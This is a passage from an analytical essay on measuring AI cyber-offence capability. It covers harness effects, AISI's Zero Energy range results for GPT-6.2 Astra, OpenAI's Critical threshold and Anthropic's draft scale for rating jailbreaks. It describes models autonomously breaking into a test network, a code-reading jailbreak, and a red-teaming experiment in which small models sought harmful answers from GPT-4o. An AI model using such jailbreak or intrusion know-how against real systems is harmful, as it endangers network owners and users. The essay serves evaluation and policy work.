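An attacker with that rate would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 failures in a row, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Those 299 runs would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy.

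If a harness prevents a model from showing an ability, more runs in that harness won't reveal it. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks some ability. If the model has it, there is a 40% chance that the harness hides it completely, and otherwise the model succeeds in 30% of runs. Ten failures lower the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 29%. After another thousand failures, the probability is still 29%, because the remaining explanations are that the model lacks the ability or that the harness hides it. Ten failures in a second harness, with an independent 40% chance of hiding the ability, would lower the probability to 15%. The drop would be smaller in practice if the same engineers built both harnesses and made the same mistakes. Failure is therefore most informative when evaluators have tried several strong harnesses and larger budgets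 no longer raise the score.

OpenAI took account of this problem when it announced, before Astra's release, that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Under this approach, a developer adds safeguards unless it has good evidence that a model is below the threshold. Some models will get unnecessary restrictions, but a poor harness is less likely to make a dangerous model look safe.

### When only an elaborate harness succeeds

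A model may fail in every plain harness and succeed in one that took specialists months to build. Whether the model meets the threshold then depends on who could build or obtain that harness. A state agency could probably build it, while a beginner would have to download it after somebody published it. Few attackers could afford the hardware used for AgentFlow's search for Chrome bugs, but copying a finished harness costs almost nothing.

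Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that Claude Mythos was the only one of 18 models to complete a break-in on a live network, and that a cheap harness then closed the gap. A government that had restricted Claude Mythos because of the first ranking would have relied on a lead that cheap software could remove. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Booz Allen sells cyber security services, so it benefits from alarm about AI attacks, but this conclusion is reasonable if the harness did what Constantin describes.

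Attackers already use harnesses built by other people. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen attackers run software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC also says that the weaknesses they exploit are not new and that the tools give them no new capability. The attackers' use of this software shows that harnesses spread, but it is not evidence that the ones in circulation could take a model to OpenAI's Critical level.

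Which harnesses count also depends on which attackers a threshold covers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally don't address skilled, well-funded groups, although these could do the most harm. Under a threshold for low-skilled attackers, an evaluator could reasonably exclude a harness that only a state could build, at least until it leaks. OpenAI's Critical level doesn't specify an attacker, so a harness that any well-funded group could build should count.

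Evaluators should also look at what the harness contains. If its prompts or test inputs include an expert's knowledge of a specific target, a person has in effect helped with the attack in advance, and the success is poor evidence that the model needs no human intervention. General advice, such as a reminder to check whether an exploit worked, is less of a problem because it would help on any target. Evaluators can also run an older public model in the same harness, because if that model succeeds too, restricting the new one would not remove the danger.

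### The December result and OpenAI's "Critical" level

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. This result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-6 Astra also compromised the network without human help in all 11 of its completed runs.

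According to Thesis9, AISI believes this result supports OpenAI's Critical rating because the models planned and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given a high-level goal. This is OpenAI's second route to that rating. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test conditions, which can be compared with OpenAI's wording for that route.

| Requirement | Conditions on Zero Energy | Match |
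|---|---|---|
| A new strategy | No planted route; the models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools | Good |
| Only a high-level goal | One objective and no other guidance, though the objective was narrow | Good |
| An attack from start to finish | A set-up error gave the models extra access at the start | Partial |
| Hardened targets | One small network with automated protection on its machines, but no defenders, one Windows protection switched off and patches from before September 2026 | Partial |

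AISI had meant the models to break into the network's outer machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services directly, although they still had no passwords. AISI describes this as starting from an assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Some real attackers start there, for example after buying access from another criminal. But a complete attack would normally include getting in, and these runs don't show how often the models could have done that.

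OpenAI uses the threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs, so evaluators were right to test what the model can do with its safeguards disabled. The result is a poor guide to what someone could do with the public version.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model might have improved them. This is correct for Zero Energy itself, but the same models might do much worse on a fully patched network with a security team watching it, so the results are not a floor for that kind of network.

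Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* finds that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". In tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so active defenders might have reduced Astra's lead on Zero Energy. Irregular's finding on hardened targets and AISI's can both be right if Irregular's standard for "fully hardened" is stricter than OpenAI's for "hardened". Developers have not agreed on a definition of "hardened", so a critic could accept every measurement and still dispute the rating.

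If "hardened" is read in its ordinary sense, the December result is good evidence that both Astra models meet most of the second route, though the initial break-in is still untested. The result is not direct evidence about the first route, which requires exploits for many real systems. Twelve more runs on a corrected network would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test one starting point outside the network and one inside.

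The same test is weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High. The model failed every attempt, which is consistent with that rating, but AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI did not measure how much any of the models could help a human attacker, so the result doesn't show whether they meet a threshold based on uplift.

### Comparison with what is already public

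After a dispute with the US government in June 2026, Anthropic drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. Riegler and colleagues report that the draft scores each jailbreak from 0 to 4, based on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. The score is 0 if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert input.

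The harness condition prevents comparisons that unfairly favor either the jailbroken model or the public one. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a flaw after 100 attempts with a debugger, and a public model misses it when asked once in a chat window. The public model might have found it with the same harness and number of attempts, so this comparison can't show that the jailbreak added anything. The condition also prevents a company from dismissing a finding on the grounds that a public model succeeded with an expert's help. AISLE's first test, which gave public models only the faulty functions, would not meet this condition.

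The draft distinguishes getting past a safeguard from gaining a harmful ability. In an experiment by Riegler and colleagues, a group of very small models made 225 attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge scored 61% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successful. One of the researchers then read the answers scored as successful and found usable harmful content in 46% of all attempts on GPT-4o and in none on Claude. The judge had often counted Claude's refusals as successes when they followed the requested format. A buyer who relied on the judge's scores and rejected any model with a success rate above 30% would have rejected both. The researcher's exact figures depend on one person's judgement, but three automated graders using a published set of criteria also found GPT-4o more harmful.

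The June dispute was largely about this kind of comparison. A US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic understood that the reason was a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking a model to read code and fix its flaws. It argued that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, which would mean the jailbreak had added little or nothing.

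Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Testing it would require comparing what the jailbroken model and several public models found in the same code, using the same harness and budget. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after CAISI tested the models' safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Restoring access did not settle the dispute, because strong safeguards don't show whether the original jailbreak gave anyone a new ability.

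The zero rule is sound, but it leaves important terms undefined. A public model might need 20 times as many runs to find the same flaw, and evaluators could disagree about whether that is a reasonable time. Scoring one finding at a time can also hide a gain in scale. Public tools might match each of 1,000 findings separately, while only the new model could produce all 1,000 in a day. The Frontier Model Forum also does not specify how to treat small amounts of help that add up across many attackers.

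### Who should assess the harness

Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever assembles a harness should have a duty to assess what the complete system can do, because offensive capability belongs to the system and comes partly from the assembler's choices. They say European law already tends to assign responsibility to whoever controls a product. For example, a manufacturer that builds open-source software into a product must check that software and is responsible for the security of the whole product.

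The EU's AI Act has no clear category for someone who builds a harness around another company's model. Under European Commission guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. Building a harness uses no training compute, so it cannot meet that threshold.

One objection is that the Act already covers anyone who puts an AI system into service. Riegler and colleagues reply that many harnesses built for evaluation stay inside one organisation and never reach the market, so this rule may not apply. The rule about substantially modifying a high-risk system may not apply either, because it is unclear whether a general-purpose open-weight model counts as one. They conclude only that coverage is uncertain, not that the law has a complete gap.

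Another objection is that restricting models gives defenders more time. Riegler and colleagues agree, but think it gives them less time than policymakers assume. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview, AISI reported that another developer's model had similar scores and had also completed "The Last Ones". This reply is not very convincing, because the second developer could also monitor its users and refuse requests. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, which is a better measure of how much time restrictions give defenders.

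Critics can also point to Riegler and colleagues' own experiment, in which the small model's inputs triggered none of the planted bugs without the handcrafted parts. If building a good harness takes expertise, restricting the best models still stops most attackers. The researchers reply that policy is mainly aimed at states and organised criminals, who have that expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once it is published. The second point is strong, but the first doesn't fit the developers' thresholds, which mostly concern low-skilled attackers.

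Attackers would also ignore any duty to assess their harnesses. Riegler and colleagues accept this and limit the duty to people who report capability figures or rely on them, such as evaluators and buyers. The duty is meant to make those figures accurate, and they still consider restrictions on models necessary against attackers. But someone who publishes a powerful harness without reporting results would apparently have no duty, even though the harness could increase what thousands of people can do. That person may also be unable to foresee which models others will run in it a year later.

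Under the proposal, model developers would still be responsible for publishing their results as lower bounds, with a description of the harness and budget. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about what others could achieve with a model is also the best argument for restricting access to it. The case for the duty is strongest when an evaluator's figures will influence a government or a buyer, because the evaluator chose the harness and can best explain what it contributed.

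### When a judgement goes out of date

A correct judgement that a model is below a risk threshold can become wrong as the best available harness improves and the price of running it falls, even if the model's weights stay the same.

For thresholds that compare a model with public tools, the judgement can also change in the other direction. The Decoder reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on "The Last Ones" as the older closed model Opus 4.5, and that open models were about seven months behind on that test. A jailbreak that scored 3 on Anthropic's scale in January could score 0 in August if public models had caught up by then. The attack would be just as harmful, but the jailbroken model would no longer add much to what attackers could already do. However, AISI warns that the past gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent advances of Mythos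 Preview and GPT-5.5.

A developer can allow for later improvements by acting before the measured score reaches the threshold. One simple rule is to act when

$$S + e + g \ge T$$

where *S* is the measured score, *e* is an allowance for sampling error, *g* is the improvement expected from better harnesses and cheaper compute before the next test, and *T* is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and a model scores 22%, with an allowance of 10 points for sampling error. Over the previous six months, outside engineers raised an older model's score by 12 points without changing its weights. If the next test is six months away, the total is 44% and the developer can wait. If it is a year away and progress continues at the same rate, the total is 56% and the developer should act now. More frequent testing therefore allows a smaller margin.

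The weak point is *g*, because a harness that adds 12 points to one model may add far more to another. On long attacks, a small improvement can also raise the success rate sharply. In the earlier eight-step example, allowing one retry per step raised the stronger model's success rate from 17% to 72%, far more than a 12-point margin would cover. Evaluators should therefore track how far each run gets, since a model that often reaches the seventh of eight steps may need only a slightly better harness to finish. They should also retest before the planned date if somebody publishes a much better harness or prices fall sharply.

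The margin matters most for open-weight models. If a new harness makes a hosted model more dangerous than expected, its developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. Developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so Riegler and colleagues want them to do this testing before release. For an open-weight model, *g* has to cover every improvement in harnesses for as long as people keep using the weights.
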